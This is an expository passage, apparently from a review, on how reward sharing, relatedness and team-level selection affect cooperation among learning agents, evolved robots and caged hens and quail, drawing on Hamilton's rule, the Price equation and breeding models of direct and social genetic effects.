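At full sharing, cooperating raises an agent's own score by (B − C)/n. When B is fixed, this signal shrinks as 1/n and becomes hard to distinguish from the effects of teammates' choices. The score then no longer shows who earned it, which is called the credit-assignment problem. An idle agent receives the same reinforcement as the teammates who did the work, and researchers call an agent that stays idle for this reason a lazy agent.

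In the model above, the incentive to cooperate still grows steadily with s, from zero at the threshold to its maximum at full sharing. Full sharing would therefore be best if agents only had to learn to cooperate. But they also have to learn private skills, such as finding their way or picking fruit efficiently. A skill that brings an agent one extra unit of reward and affects nobody else raises that agent's score by 1 − s + s/n, which falls to 1/n at full sharing, so more sharing weakens the incentive to learn such skills.

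*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) measured how much reward agents must share before cooperation is in their own interest, using two games for seven agents. In Commons Harvest, agents pick apples from patches that regrow only while some apples remain. In Clean Up, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a river, which earns no reward. Each agent had its own network, trained with PPO. To make the test hard, the researchers first trained the agents without sharing, then raised the shared fraction in steps.

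In Commons Harvest, the seven agents' average harvest rose abruptly from 295 apples at s = 0.78 to 540 at s = 0.82, while the standard deviation across five runs fell from 171 to 45. The threshold in Clean Up lies between 0.82 and 0.88, but the evidence is weaker, since the average rose only from 4,173 to 4,613 and the spread within each condition was about as large as the rise. The corresponding threshold for the weight a, the value an agent places on another's apple relative to its own, is between 0.33 and 0.40 in Commons Harvest and between 0.40 and 0.50 in Clean Up. If Hamilton's rule holds in these games, each apple an agent gained by overharvesting reduced the others' total harvest by between 2.5 and 3 apples.

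When Willis and colleagues trained new agents that had only ever played alone, those sharing at the threshold did better in both games than those with a pure team reward. They suggest that full sharing did worse because of credit assignment problems and lazy agents. This fits the reward shares in Commons Harvest, where an agent keeps 29% of the value of the apples it collects at the threshold, but 14% at full sharing. The loss from learning together was large. One agent alone collected more apples than all seven did under a team reward, so the team would have done better if six of them had stayed in an empty corner. Agents that shared slightly less than the threshold also learned to cooperate from this fresh start, though more slowly. The measured threshold is therefore the amount of sharing that gets agents out of selfish habits, and less may be enough to prevent those habits.

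*Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano, 2026) also found that a mixed reward worked best. The researchers ranked recorded episodes by how well the group withstood disruptions, such as a sudden loss of apples, and inferred a shared reward from the ranking. Some versions of this reward made agents so cautious that they ate few apples. Adding each agent's own consumption to the shared reward gave a better balance. With this mixed reward, a group of four agents ate its last apple in 6 of 50 episodes, compared with 25 of 50 for ordinary PPO, and ate more apples in total (22.9 against 16.7). The shared reward included hand-chosen hints, such as each agent's distance from the nearest apple, so sharing may not account for all of the improvement.

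### Rewards weighted by similarity

Hamilton's rule suggests weighting each teammate's reward by how closely related that teammate is to the agent. In *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025) gave each of 64 Q-learning agents a genotype of six genes, with two variants per gene. The agents played prisoner's dilemmas in which cooperating lowered an agent's own payoff by c and raised the other player's by b. Each agent's reward was its own payoff plus h times the other player's payoff, where h was the fraction of genes the two had in common. Agents could recognise their opponents but could not see their genes.

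The agents learned to cooperate with opponents for whom c/b was below h, and always defected without the added term. Rosseau and colleagues present this as agreement with Hamilton's rule, but the reward already contains the rule. Cooperating changes an agent's reward by hb − c, whatever the opponent does, so any competent learner will cooperate exactly when hb exceeds c. The experiment tests whether 64 agents can learn this at the same time, but not whether selection or learning would produce Hamilton's rule on its own.

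The weight h also differs from the relatedness used in the Price equation. Two random genotypes from this population agree on half their genes on average, so strangers have an h of 0.5 but a relatedness of zero. For any pair, relatedness is 2h − 1. Two agents that agree on four of six genes therefore have an h of 0.67 but a relatedness of 0.33. If c/b is 0.5, the reward makes them help each other, although natural selection would not favour helping.

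In another experiment, each agent used one strategy against all its neighbours in a network of eight communities, with one genotype per community. Cooperation was more common when agents had fewer links to other communities and when b/c was higher. We would also expect this from the reward. If all of an agent's links are inside its community, its average similarity to its neighbours is 1, so cooperating should increase its reward on average once b/c exceeds 1. If links between communities are as likely as links within them, the average similarity is 0.49 and the threshold is about 2. Some agents cooperated even without the similarity term, which this reasoning does not explain.

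### Sharing the work as well as the reward

Teammates who receive equal rewards may not put in equal effort. *Incentivising cooperation by judging a group's performance by its weakest member* (Schossau, Shirmohammadi and Hintze, 2025) compared three ways to score groups of four simulated foragers. Depending on the scheme, every member received the average, highest or lowest of the four members' food totals. Because members of a group always had identical scores, none of the schemes has a within-team term. The schemes differ in which groups score highest.

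The foragers evolved for 50,000 generations, in 40 repetitions of each condition. They could hand food to one another and signal with beeps. Among groups of clones, scoring by the weakest member produced about as much food as scoring by the average, and the members collected nearly equal amounts. Scoring by the best member concentrated the food in one agent. Reinforcement learning gave a similar ordering when one policy controlled all four foragers. The weakest-member score also has a credit problem, because an agent that is already ahead cannot raise the score by collecting more. It can raise the score by giving food to the agent furthest behind, or by not hiding food from it. None of the conditions rewarded agents for their own food alone, so the experiment cannot show how much sharing the reward contributed.

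Full averaging left one agent doing all the cleaning in Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*. They trained pairs of agents in a version of Clean Up where half of all cleaning attempts failed. With s = 1, collective reward rose from 0.12 to 0.18 per step, but in all ten runs one agent cleaned and the other only ate. Wei and colleagues then replaced the average with

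u = (0.3 × own^ρ + 0.7 × other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where "own" and "other" are the two agents' future rewards and ρ was 0.2. When ρ is below 1, an extra apple for the other agent counts for more the further behind that agent is. Both agents cleaned in nine of ten runs, and collective reward reached 0.31. On the normal version, both cleaned in six of ten.

The formula changes both altruism and fairness. Even when the agents are level, each values the other's apple 2.3 times as much as its own, which goes beyond full sharing. Wei and colleagues separated the two effects by varying ρ, which controls fairness, while keeping the weights fixed. Lowering ρ divided the cleaning more equally but did not noticeably change how much the pair cleaned in total. Making the agents more altruistic, by putting a larger weight on the other agent, increased the total.

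*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) reports the same split in groups of five. Agents that added the others' average outcome to their own reward produced the most, 1,530 apples per episode, but the poorest agent ended up with nothing and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. If each agent works for a different owner, the cleaners' owners get nothing from this arrangement, even though it could be called an efficient division of labour because the cleaners' training reward includes part of what the others eat.

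### When agents cannot see each other's rewards

All these methods require someone to know every agent's reward. A designer who runs the whole training program has that information, but agents from different companies may not. Mohamed and colleagues let each agent learn a model of its own reward and apply it to what it sees other agents do. An agent that has learned from experience how much reward an apple gives can assume that another agent gets the same reward for eating one.

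They tested the method on eight fresh runs per condition. In Escape Room, an agent loses 1 for pulling a lever, and if enough agents pull at once, each agent waiting at the door receives 10. Agents trained by ordinary PPO never learned to pull the lever and earned nothing, while the best versions of the new method reached the group's maximum of 17 with five agents. The linear threshold does not apply to this game. When two of five agents are already pulling, a third agent loses 1 by joining them but gives the two agents at the door 10 each, so an s of just over 0.2 is enough. A pull achieves nothing if nobody else is pulling, so no amount of sharing makes it worthwhile.

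In Clean Up, the most equal version combined these estimates with a penalty for earning more or less than the others and a forecast of what each agent would earn next. It produced about 12% fewer apples than the most productive agents with access to true rewards, but every agent did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples. The forecast mattered because a cleaner's earnings look low until the apples grow. But when agents could see only part of the map, the forecast became misleading and cooperation under this penalty collapsed. Another version left the reward unchanged and used the estimates to adjust how strongly training reinforced each action. It held up better with a partial view, but it averaged over all the other agents, so each agent's actions counted for less as the group grew.

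Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, studied pairs in which only one agent uses such a method. Their agent predicts how its partner will respond to each action, estimates what the outcome would be worth to it in the partner's position, and adds that to the action's value. An agent that always did this was easy to exploit, earning 0.7 per round in a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a PPO learner that earned 3.7. The threshold for s assumes that the designer applies the same sharing rule to every agent, so it does not protect an agent that gives weight to its partner's reward if the partner gives no weight to the agent's reward.

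Morri and colleagues therefore let the agent switch to a hostile policy for a while whenever its partner's choices left it worse off than it expected from a cooperator. The pair's total reward was 5.99 out of a possible 6, compared with 2 for two PPO learners. Defecting lowered the partner's later reward, so the partner did better by cooperating, even without any transfer of reward. Switching helped less in a small version of Clean Up, where the pair's reward was 16 with the switching agent and 18 with the one that always cooperated, a difference well within the variation between runs.

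Their comparison also included QMIX, which trains both agents on their joint reward. QMIX failed to reach the best outcome in the prisoner's dilemma, even though joint reward makes cooperation the better action whatever the partner does. By the formula above, an s just over 0.5 would be enough to favor cooperation in this game, so the failure came from the learning rather than the incentives.

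## How does it matter who is on the team?

The sharing thresholds in the last section apply to teams formed at random. Grouping similar agents lowers them, because it raises relatedness (r) and with it the between-team share of variation (R). The simplest way to group similar agents is to put copies of the same agent on a team. If the designer draws the originals at random from a large population, r is the chance that a randomly chosen teammate is a copy of the agent, because copies always match in the trait and other teammates match no more often than strangers do.

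Take a team of eight with three copies of one agent, three of another and two of a third. An agent has on average 1.75 copies among its seven teammates, so r is 0.25. For a public good with B = 2 and C = 1, the mixtures compare as follows:

| Copies in a team of eight | r | R | Reward sharing needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All different | 0 | 0.13 | 86% |
| 3, 3 and 2 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 48% |
| 6, 1 and 1 | 0.54 | 0.59 | none |
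| 7 and 1 | 0.75 | 0.78 | none |
| All the same | 1 | 1 | none |

### The robot test of Hamilton's rule

Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) used these five mixtures in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*. Their simulated robots foraged in 200 groups of eight. Each group had eight food items in its arena, and a robot delivered an item by pushing it to the white wall. A small neural network with 33 connection weights, each set by one gene, controlled the robot. Two of the network's outputs drove the wheels. The third determined whether the robot kept a delivered item, which earned it c points, or shared it, which earned it nothing and gave b/7 points to each of the other seven.

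After each generation, the program drew parents from all 1,600 robots in proportion to their scores, then recombined and mutated their genes. Waibel and colleagues tested every combination of the five levels of relatedness and five ratios of c to b. For each of the 25 combinations, they evolved 20 separate populations for 500 generations. The robots all looked alike and had no memory, so they could not favour their own clones.

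The genes were random at first, and the robots shared about half of their food. By the end, sharing was high wherever r exceeded c/b and close to zero wherever r was smaller. Where r equalled c/b, sharing should bring neither a gain nor a loss on average, so only chance should change how much the robots share. The average stayed near one half, but the separate populations diverged, with a standardised variance between them of 0.204, compared with less than 0.02 in the other conditions.

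This is a better test than that of Rosseau and colleagues, who wrote similarity into the reward. Here a robot's score included only the food it kept and the food others gave it, so relatedness affected the score only through how the robots were grouped. But the rule already follows from the Price equation when payoffs are additive, copies are exact and sharing is the only trait that affects the score. It was still unclear whether mutation, chance or the workings of the network would make the prediction fail.

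Many models assume weak selection, meaning that individuals differ only slightly in fitness, but over 40% of medium-sized mutations changed a robot's foraging performance by more than 25%. Some mutations altered both foraging and sharing. In almost 60% of cases, a mutation's effect depended on which variant of another gene the robot carried. The rule still predicted the direction of change in every condition.

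Other parts of the design were simple. The payoffs were additive, so a shared item was worth the same no matter how many other robots shared. Payoffs in many team tasks are not additive. For example, two halves of a password are worth far more together than apart. Relatedness came from one generation of cloning unrelated founders, which makes the various biological definitions of r agree. The robots also competed with the whole population to become parents. If the program had chosen parents separately within each team, the between-team term would have vanished and no amount of cloning would have helped. Winfield (2024), in *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, classes the research group's robot work as an abstract model of social animals in general rather than a particular species.

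### Helping and coordinating

Pairing clones worked just as reliably in a task where robots had to rescue each other. André and Nolfi (2016), in *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, evolved robots that foraged in pairs and got stuck at random moments. A stuck robot came free five times faster if its partner drove up and waited, which left the partner less time to forage. When partners were clones, robots evolved to help in all ten populations, and the best robots helped about four times as often as they would have by accident. Helping stayed very rare in all ten populations where partners were strangers. The best robots in those populations helped less often than they would have by accident, because they kept away from stuck partners to avoid collisions.

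André and Nolfi also bred a helper by artificial selection, started ten populations with it, and paired its descendants with strangers. Helping soon declined in all ten populations, just as cooperation declined when random reshuffling broke up the two teams of ten.

The results were much less reliable in a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters do best by going after the same large prey. Bernard, André and Bredeche (2016), in *To Cooperate or Not to Cooperate*, gave robots 50 points for a hare and 500 each for a stag caught together. A robot that caught a stag alone got nothing. The populations first evolved to hunt hares, then evolved for 3,000 generations with both kinds of prey. With strangers as partners, stag hunting appeared in one of 30 runs, where stags made up less than 30% of the catch. With clones as partners, it took over in four of 30 runs, and stags made up more than three-quarters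 of the catch in two others.

Altruism and coordination fail for different reasons. Helping leaves an altruist worse off even when everybody else helps, so a free rider always does better and only relatedness keeps altruism going. Nobody gains by deserting a successful stag hunt, since that means giving up 500 points for 50, but that cooperation is hard to evolve in the first place. A clone that starts chasing stags has a partner that does so too, but the two must still reach the same stag. The successful pairs did this by circling each other as they closed in, so that each kept the other in view. A mutant with half of that skill catches few stags and misses hares, so selection works against it even when relatedness is 1.

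Two further results suggest that the skill was the main obstacle. When Bernard and colleagues paid 50 points for a stag caught alone, which removed the risk, strangers still switched completely to stags in only two of 30 runs. When they replaced the neural network with a single gene that chose between hare and stag, all 30 populations learned to cooperate without any clones. Rescuing a partner was probably easier to evolve because even drifting towards the partner freed it sooner.

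### Copies as training partners

Learning agents often train by self-play, in which an agent's partner is a copy of itself, or share one set of network parameters across a team. If an evolutionary program scores whole networks this way, it is pairing clones and r is 1. In gradient learning, agents that share a network have an r of zero under the ordinary update, as explained earlier, but a designer can change the update. Suppose cooperating costs an agent c and gives its partner b. If the agent cooperates with probability p and its copy with probability q, the agent's expected reward is

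bq − cp

The ordinary update holds q fixed, so the slope of the reward with respect to p is −c and the agent learns to defect. If the update accounts for the fact that q always equals p, the reward is (b − c)p, its slope is b − c, and the agent learns to cooperate whenever b exceeds c. These two updates correspond to r = 0 and r = 1 in Hamilton's rule. *Best Response Shaping* (2024) includes an update of the second kind and a proof that, in symmetric games, it is equivalent to self-play with reward sharing.

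Results in the repeated prisoner's dilemma also depend on the algorithm. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017), ordinary policy-gradient self-play produced cooperation reliably only when cooperating was the better choice whatever the partner did. In *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023), Q-learners that start with suitably optimistic estimates move from constant defection to Pavlov, a strategy that cooperates after any round in which both players made the same choice. The analysis covers copies that never explore, which always act alike and so learn only from rounds in which both cooperate or both defect, as r = 1 would suggest.

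An agent could also use its similarity to other agents when deciding what to do. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes idealised agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Each agent treats its choice as evidence of what a similar agent will choose, so it cooperates with an exact copy even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma.

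We can't infer much from this about how an agent will treat strangers, because it never trained with any. A rescuing robot that cannot tell copies of itself from strangers would presumably help both, and strangers could exploit it, while an agent that can tell them apart might help only its copies. An agent that cooperates with a stranger may also fail to cooperate with a copy. The agents in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026), which infer their partner's intentions, keep cooperating with a fixed tit-for-tat player, which repeats its partner's last move. But when two of these agents play each other, an accidental defection can set off a spiral of mutual hostility.

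Adding unfamiliar partners to training can even create cooperation. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against a randomly drawn fixed strategy, without being told which it was facing. The agents learned to cooperate with one another, but they learned to defect if they trained only against another learner or if a label identified the partner.

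Weis and colleagues trace the effect to adaptation within a game. Playing varied opponents teaches an agent to work out its partner's strategy and adjust to it, which lets others pressure it into cooperating. When two such agents pressure each other, both end up cooperating. In a repeated game, the partner's response can benefit a cooperator later, which lowers the net cost c. Higher relatedness r doesn't explain the result, because the strangers make partners less alike on average. Training on such mixtures is still unusual. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) points out that researchers use existing test suites for mixed-motive games to evaluate agents, not to train them.

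### Agents that choose their partners

Teammates can also end up alike without a designer assigning the teams. In *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (2024), agents in a continuously evolving population came to feed their relatives although nobody had grouped them. Learning agents can do something similar by choosing whom to play with.

Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, let Q-learners choose their partners in an early experiment. Before each round of a prisoner's dilemma, every agent saw the others' last moves and picked a partner, who could not refuse. At first nearly all agents defected. Then they learned to pick partners who had just cooperated, and to exploit them. That made it worthwhile to retaliate, and as tit-for-tat spread, exploitation brought less and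 less reward. After about 15,000 episodes, most encounters ended in mutual cooperation. Agents paired at random learned to defect and kept defecting.

In this experiment, cooperators meet each other more often and also punish defectors. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, isolate the first effect by studying agents that cannot react to a partner's past moves. Each agent cooperates with a probability y that stays fixed until its next update. Across the population, y has mean m and variance V. Two agents play a round together. If both cooperate, they stay together for a second round; otherwise, each draws a new partner at random.

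An agent that defects in the first round always gets a new partner, who cooperates with probability m. An agent that cooperates keeps its partner with probability y, and that partner cooperates again with probability y. The expected cooperation it meets in the second round is therefore

E(y²) + (1 − m)m = m + V

Cooperating in the first round thus brings an extra bV in the second. The update adds up the effects of both rounds, each of which has a cost of c, so the average agent learns to cooperate if

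bV > 2c

This is Hamilton's rule with V/2 in place of r. The variance of a probability is at most 1/4, which occurs when half the agents always cooperate and half never do. Two rounds of this sorting therefore act like a relatedness of at most one-eighth, the same as between cousins. For cooperation to grow over two rounds, b must exceed 8c (Russell and colleagues state the looser bound of 4c), though longer episodes relax this condition. If all pairs stay together, or all separate, the extra term is zero and the population ends in defection.

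The formula also shows that partner choice has no effect in a population of identical agents, where V is zero. A designer who gives all agents the same network therefore gains nothing from letting them choose partners, at least until their policies differ. In simulations with b = 3, c = 0.1 and an initial variance of 0.05, bV is 0.15 and 2c is 0.2, so cooperation should have declined on average at first. But random experience pushed the 1,000 agents' policies further apart, and they split into a cooperative and a defecting cluster. With a high learning rate, a cooperative cluster formed even when every agent started out cooperating half the time. In the version without this randomness, cooperation can rise but never becomes universal, because a population of pure cooperators would again have no variance.

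Ren and Zeng (2024), in *Enhancing Cooperation through Selective Interaction and Long-term Experiences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found the same kind of sorting on a grid where two neighbours played only if both agreed. Agents with long memories learned to avoid defectors, and cooperators formed clusters.

More information about partners does not always help cooperators. *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (Son, Hailes and Musolesi, 2026) repeated the partner-choice experiment with 32 agents and revealed each partner's identity. When agents also saw one past action, mutual cooperation fell below 30% of encounters. A defector only had to learn to exploit the one agent it had picked, while a popular cooperator had to learn to retaliate against many. Showing agents five or ten past actions brought mutual cooperation back above 50%. Without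 identities, the longer record slowed the rise of cooperation, because defectors could use it to tell unconditional cooperators from agents that would retaliate.

### When the sign of cooperation is fake

Sorting requires some visible sign of who cooperates, and its effect on r depends on how closely the sign follows behaviour. If the designer pairs agents perfectly by a sign that is either present or absent, r is the square of the correlation between sign and cooperation. Suppose half the population cooperates and shows the sign, and a fraction f of the non-cooperators learns to show it too. Then

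r = (1 − f) / (1 + f)

With b = 3 and c = 1, the average payoffs are:

| Non-cooperators that fake the sign | r | Cooperator | Faker | Honest non-cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 2.0 | – | 0 |
| 25% | 0.60 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | – |

Fakers always earn 1 more than cooperators, because they attract the same partners but give up nothing to cooperate. They therefore spread, which lowers r. Once more than half of the non-cooperators fake the sign, rb is less than c and cooperation declines too.

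Biologists know the problem from the green-beard genes mentioned earlier. As *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) describes the standard thought experiment, only carriers of the gene can grow the green beard by which they recognise one another. If that condition fails, a mutant can grow the beard without helping. In *Perception without Self-Matching in Conditional Tag Based Cooperation* (2011), cooperation likewise survives when the same gene codes for both the sign and the behaviour, though the paper acknowledges that such a gene seems an unlikely coincidence. Nothing similar ties a neural network's messages to its conduct, so training can change one without changing the other.

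An arbitrary sign, or tag, can still support cooperation if there are many possible tags. The review *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes a model by Hales in which agents play only with others that carry the same tag. Defectors eventually ruin each cooperative group, but new groups keep forming under other tags, so average cooperation stays high even as the common tags change. According to *Evolutionary game dynamics in phenotype space* (2008), cooperation was generally hard to achieve in earlier tag models when everyone in the population mixed freely. The paper's own model, in which behaviour depends on how much two individuals differ in their observable traits, can favour cooperation without spatial structure.

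Past behaviour is a better sign than a tag because an agent can show it only by actually cooperating and giving up some reward to do so. But a record of one action is a crude guide. In the 2019 experiment, tit-for-tat agents that punished a defector looked like defectors in the next round, and other agents picked them less often. An agent's own report is a particularly poor sign when cooperation means sharing information, because an agent can easily claim to have found nothing. A designer who sorts agents by such reports will put concealers on the same teams as honest agents. Sorting by how much an agent's presence raises its teammates' rewards is harder to cheat, because an agent that withholds what it finds does not raise them.

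## What changes when whole teams are selected instead of individuals?

An evolutionary training program chooses which agents to copy after each round. It can compare all the agents individually, regardless of team, or it can compare teams and copy the members of the best ones.

### The two procedures

Individual selection has four steps:

1. Put the agents into teams, run the task and record each agent's own score.
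2. Pool the agents of all teams and draw parents from the pool, each with a chance proportional to its score.
3. Copy the parents, with small random changes, until the population is back to its original size.
4. Put the copies into new teams.

Team selection changes step 2. The program adds up the scores of each team's members, draws teams in proportion to these totals, and takes parents from the drawn teams regardless of their individual scores. Every member of a team then has the same fitness, so the within-team term is zero. This is equivalent to sharing all reward (s = 1) and then selecting individuals in proportion to their scores.

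The table below applies the Price equation to one round of each procedure, for a large population in teams of ten. In one column the trait is cooperation, with the fitness formula used for teams A and B. In the other it is a private skill, which adds 1 to the agent's own fitness and does not affect its teammates' fitness. In both cases, half of the agents start with the trait and mean fitness is 7.

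| Teams | Selection | Change in share of cooperators (percentage points) | Change in share of skilled agents (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Individual | −1.8 | +3.6 |
| Random | Team | +1.4 | +0.4 |
| Clones | Individual | +14.3 | +3.6 |
| Clones | Team | +14.3 | +3.6 |

Selecting whole teams gives the same result as selecting individuals when teammates are clones, because they do not differ in the trait. With random teams, team selection makes cooperation spread, while individual selection makes it decline. But team selection spreads the private skill only a tenth as fast as individual selection does, because only a tenth of the variation lies between teams.

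The result also depends on what the program does with the copies. The textbook chapter *Associative Effects* distinguishes a "migrant pool", in which the offspring of selected groups mix freely, from a "propagule pool", in which each group reproduces as a unit. If the program copies teams A and B as units, without mutation, the share of cooperators reaches 71% after five rounds and levels off at 80%, because the program can multiply team A but never improve it. Under individual selection, the share in the same two teams peaked at about 60% before the cooperators disappeared. If the program shuffles the copies, the between-team share of variation falls back to about a tenth in every round. Cooperation then grows slowly, but it can reach 100% because new combinations keep appearing.

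### Hens selected by the cage

Poultry breeders had to choose between selecting individuals and selecting groups long before anyone trained teams of software agents. Hens that share a cage peck one another, sometimes to death. An aggressive hen may also take most of the feed, which benefits her but harms the rest of the cage. A breeder who picks the best individual layers can therefore end up breeding more aggressive hens.

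*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes a programme, begun in 1982 with a line of White Leghorns, that selected whole cages instead of individual hens. Muir housed each rooster's daughters together, nine to a cage, and kept or rejected each family as a whole according to how the cage performed. Annual mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, and most of the change in survival came by the third. Average survival rose from 169 days of the year to 348, and the rate of laying rose from 52% of days to 68%. Eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237. Most of that increase came from hens staying alive, since 348 days at the original rate of laying would have given 181 eggs.

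Half-sisters have a relatedness of one-quarter, so in cages of nine the between-team share of variation, R, is one-third. In cages of unrelated hens it would have been one-ninth. Muir's method combined team selection with housing related hens together, which made the selection more effective, and we cannot tell from the results how much each contributed.

The comparison group also limits what we can conclude. Muir kept an unselected control line, but in single-bird cages, where hens can't peck each other. Its mortality in the last generation was 9.1%. The selected hens therefore survived in shared cages about as well as unselected hens did alone, but we don't know how unselected hens would have fared in shared cages that year. Craig and Muir (1996), in a companion paper also called *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, tested the selected line, the control line and a commercial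 strain in both kinds of cage at the same time, all with intact beaks. In the shared cages, the selected hens had significantly better plumage than the other two lines. Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013), in *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail*, add the missing comparison with individual selection, which made survival worse when applied to the same starting population.

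### Direct and social effects

Muir's programme worked without a detailed theory of who was doing what to whom. Bijma, Muir and van Arendonk (2007), in *Multilevel selection 1*, supplied a general one, building on work by the geneticist Bruce Griffing in the 1960s. It divides the heritable influence of an individual into two parts. The direct effect, D, is its effect on its own score. The social effect, M, is its effect on the score of each group mate. In a group of n, the score of individual i is

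Pᵢ = average score + Dᵢ + sum of the group mates' M + eᵢ

where eᵢ collects everything that is not inherited. An individual's M never appears in its own score, only in the scores of the other n − 1. Its whole contribution to the average of the next generation is its total breeding value:

T = D + (n − 1)M

In the two-team example, a cooperator's D is 0.5 lower than a non-cooperator's, and its M is 0.5 higher. With nine teammates, its T is 4 higher.

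*Associative Effects* gives a small example of how individual selection can backfire. Four unrelated individuals form a group in a population whose average score is 20, and luck plays no part.

| Individual | D | M | T | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +9 | −4 | −3 | 33 |
| 2 | +5 | −1 | +2 | 26 |
| 3 | −6 | +2 | 0 | 12 |
| 4 | −8 | +3 | +1 | 9 |

Individual 1 has the best score, partly because it is good at the task and partly because its group mates raise its score. It lowers each of their scores by 4. If the breeder chooses the two top scorers as parents, the next generation averages 20 + (−3 + 2)/2, or 19.5, which makes the population worse. The two lowest scorers would give 20.5. The best choice is individuals 2 and 4, which give 21.5, but no ranking by individual score would pick that pair.

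A breeder can correct for this by also counting the scores of an individual's group mates. Let the selection criterion be

own score + g × (sum of group mates' scores)

With g = 0 this is individual selection, and with g = 1 it is group selection. The weight g is the same quantity as a, the weight on a teammate's reward in the earlier discussion of reward sharing. The response to selection is then

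response = intensity × Cov(criterion, T) / (standard deviation of the criterion)

where the intensity measures how far above average the chosen parents are. Only the covariance can be negative, so it decides whether the population improves. In the form given by Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, it is

Cov(criterion, T) = [g + r + (n − 2)gr] Var(T) + (1 − g)(1 − r)[Var(D) + (n − 1)Cov(D, M)]

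where r is the relatedness of group mates. The part with Var(T) can never be negative. The last bracket is all that remains when a breeder selects individuals from groups of strangers, and it is negative if individuals that do well tend to do enough harm to others. It disappears if either g or r is 1.

Swapping g and r leaves the formula unchanged, so counting a teammate's score and being related to that teammate have the same effect on the direction of selection, as in Hamilton's rule.

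*Associative Effects* estimates that for six-week body weight in Japanese quail kept 16 to a cage, Var(D) = 33.7, Var(M) = 2.87 and Cov(D, M) = −5.5. The last bracket is then 33.7 − 15 × 5.5 = −48.8, so choosing the heaviest quail from cages of unrelated birds should produce lighter offspring. Var(T) is 514, and the covariance becomes positive when either r or g exceeds 0.087. For teams of 16, a g of 0.087 corresponds to sharing about 60% of reward.

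Setting g to 1 and dividing by n gives the covariance for selection on the group's average score:

Cov(group average, T) = [(1 + (n − 1)r) / n] Var(T) = R × Var(T)

This explains the claim by Bijma and colleagues that selection at higher levels always yields a positive response. The response can still be very small, since R is only 1/n in random groups.

Breeders can use this model without observing any pecking, because they can estimate M from the scores of an individual's group mates or those of its relatives' group mates. For artificial agents, M is the measure suggested earlier for sorting them into teams. Ellen and colleagues also mention a programme that used peck counts to reduce feather pecking in three generations. But watching hens takes a lot of time, and the number of pecks also depends on the victims.

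### How well the breeding model predicts

Ellen and colleagues used the model to predict how many days of survival each procedure would add per generation in laying hens, given equal selection intensity. Good survivors tended to benefit their cage mates slightly in the purebred hens, but to survive at their cage mates' expense in the crossbred hens.

| Cage mates | Purebred, individual selection | Purebred, group selection | Crossbred, individual selection | Crossbred, group selection |
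|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | +9.7 | +9.6 | −8.1 | +10.5 |
| Half-sisters | +12.6 | +16.1 | 0.0 | +17.5 |
| Full sisters | +15.5 | +22.1 | +8.1 | +24.1 |

Group selection has no advantage for unrelated purebreds. It helps when cage mates are related, or when direct effects (on the animal itself) conflict with social effects (on its cage mates). Across the species that Ellen and colleagues review, the correlation between the two effects follows no pattern. Mink that bite more also attract more bites, whereas crossbred hens that live longer are more likely to be cannibals. Some traits cannot improve under any selection procedure. For example, the average number of dominance fights won never changes, because every fight has one winner and one loser. Rewarding agents only for their rank within the team has the same limit.

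Muir and colleagues tested the effect of grouping on its own in quail. They bred two lines for weight at 43 days, using the same statistical method to choose parents in both. One line grew up in cages of 16 half-siblings and the other in cages of 16 birds from different families. Each cage received 240 grams of feed a day, and a bird that died counted as weighing nothing. Over 17 rounds of selection, the family-caged line gained 1.30 grams per round and the randomly caged line 0.13. Mortality was 6.6% in the family cages and 8.5% in the random ones.

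Muir and colleagues report that these rates did not differ significantly from the predicted ones. With the published variances, the formula predicts roughly eight times as much progress in the family cages as in the random ones if the breeder had selected birds only by their own weight. Their method also counted relatives' weights, which makes selection depend partly on the group when relatives share a cage, so the observed factor of ten is plausible.

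That calculation uses lower variances than the textbook example because Muir and colleagues adjusted for the environment that birds in a cage share. The adjustment changes the last bracket of the formula from −48.8 to +6.6. The model can therefore predict either a large loss or a small gain from individual selection in quail, depending on how one estimates its inputs.

Errors in the estimates matter even more if breeders use them to select directly for D and M. According to *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding*, Muir tried this in a companion experiment with randomly caged quail. It worked much better than ignoring social effects but fell short of the theoretical gains, probably because the estimated variances and covariances were wrong. Selection also changes these quantities as it proceeds. Caging relatives together avoids much of this difficulty, because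 an ordinary estimate of a bird's merit then includes the effect its family members have on one another.

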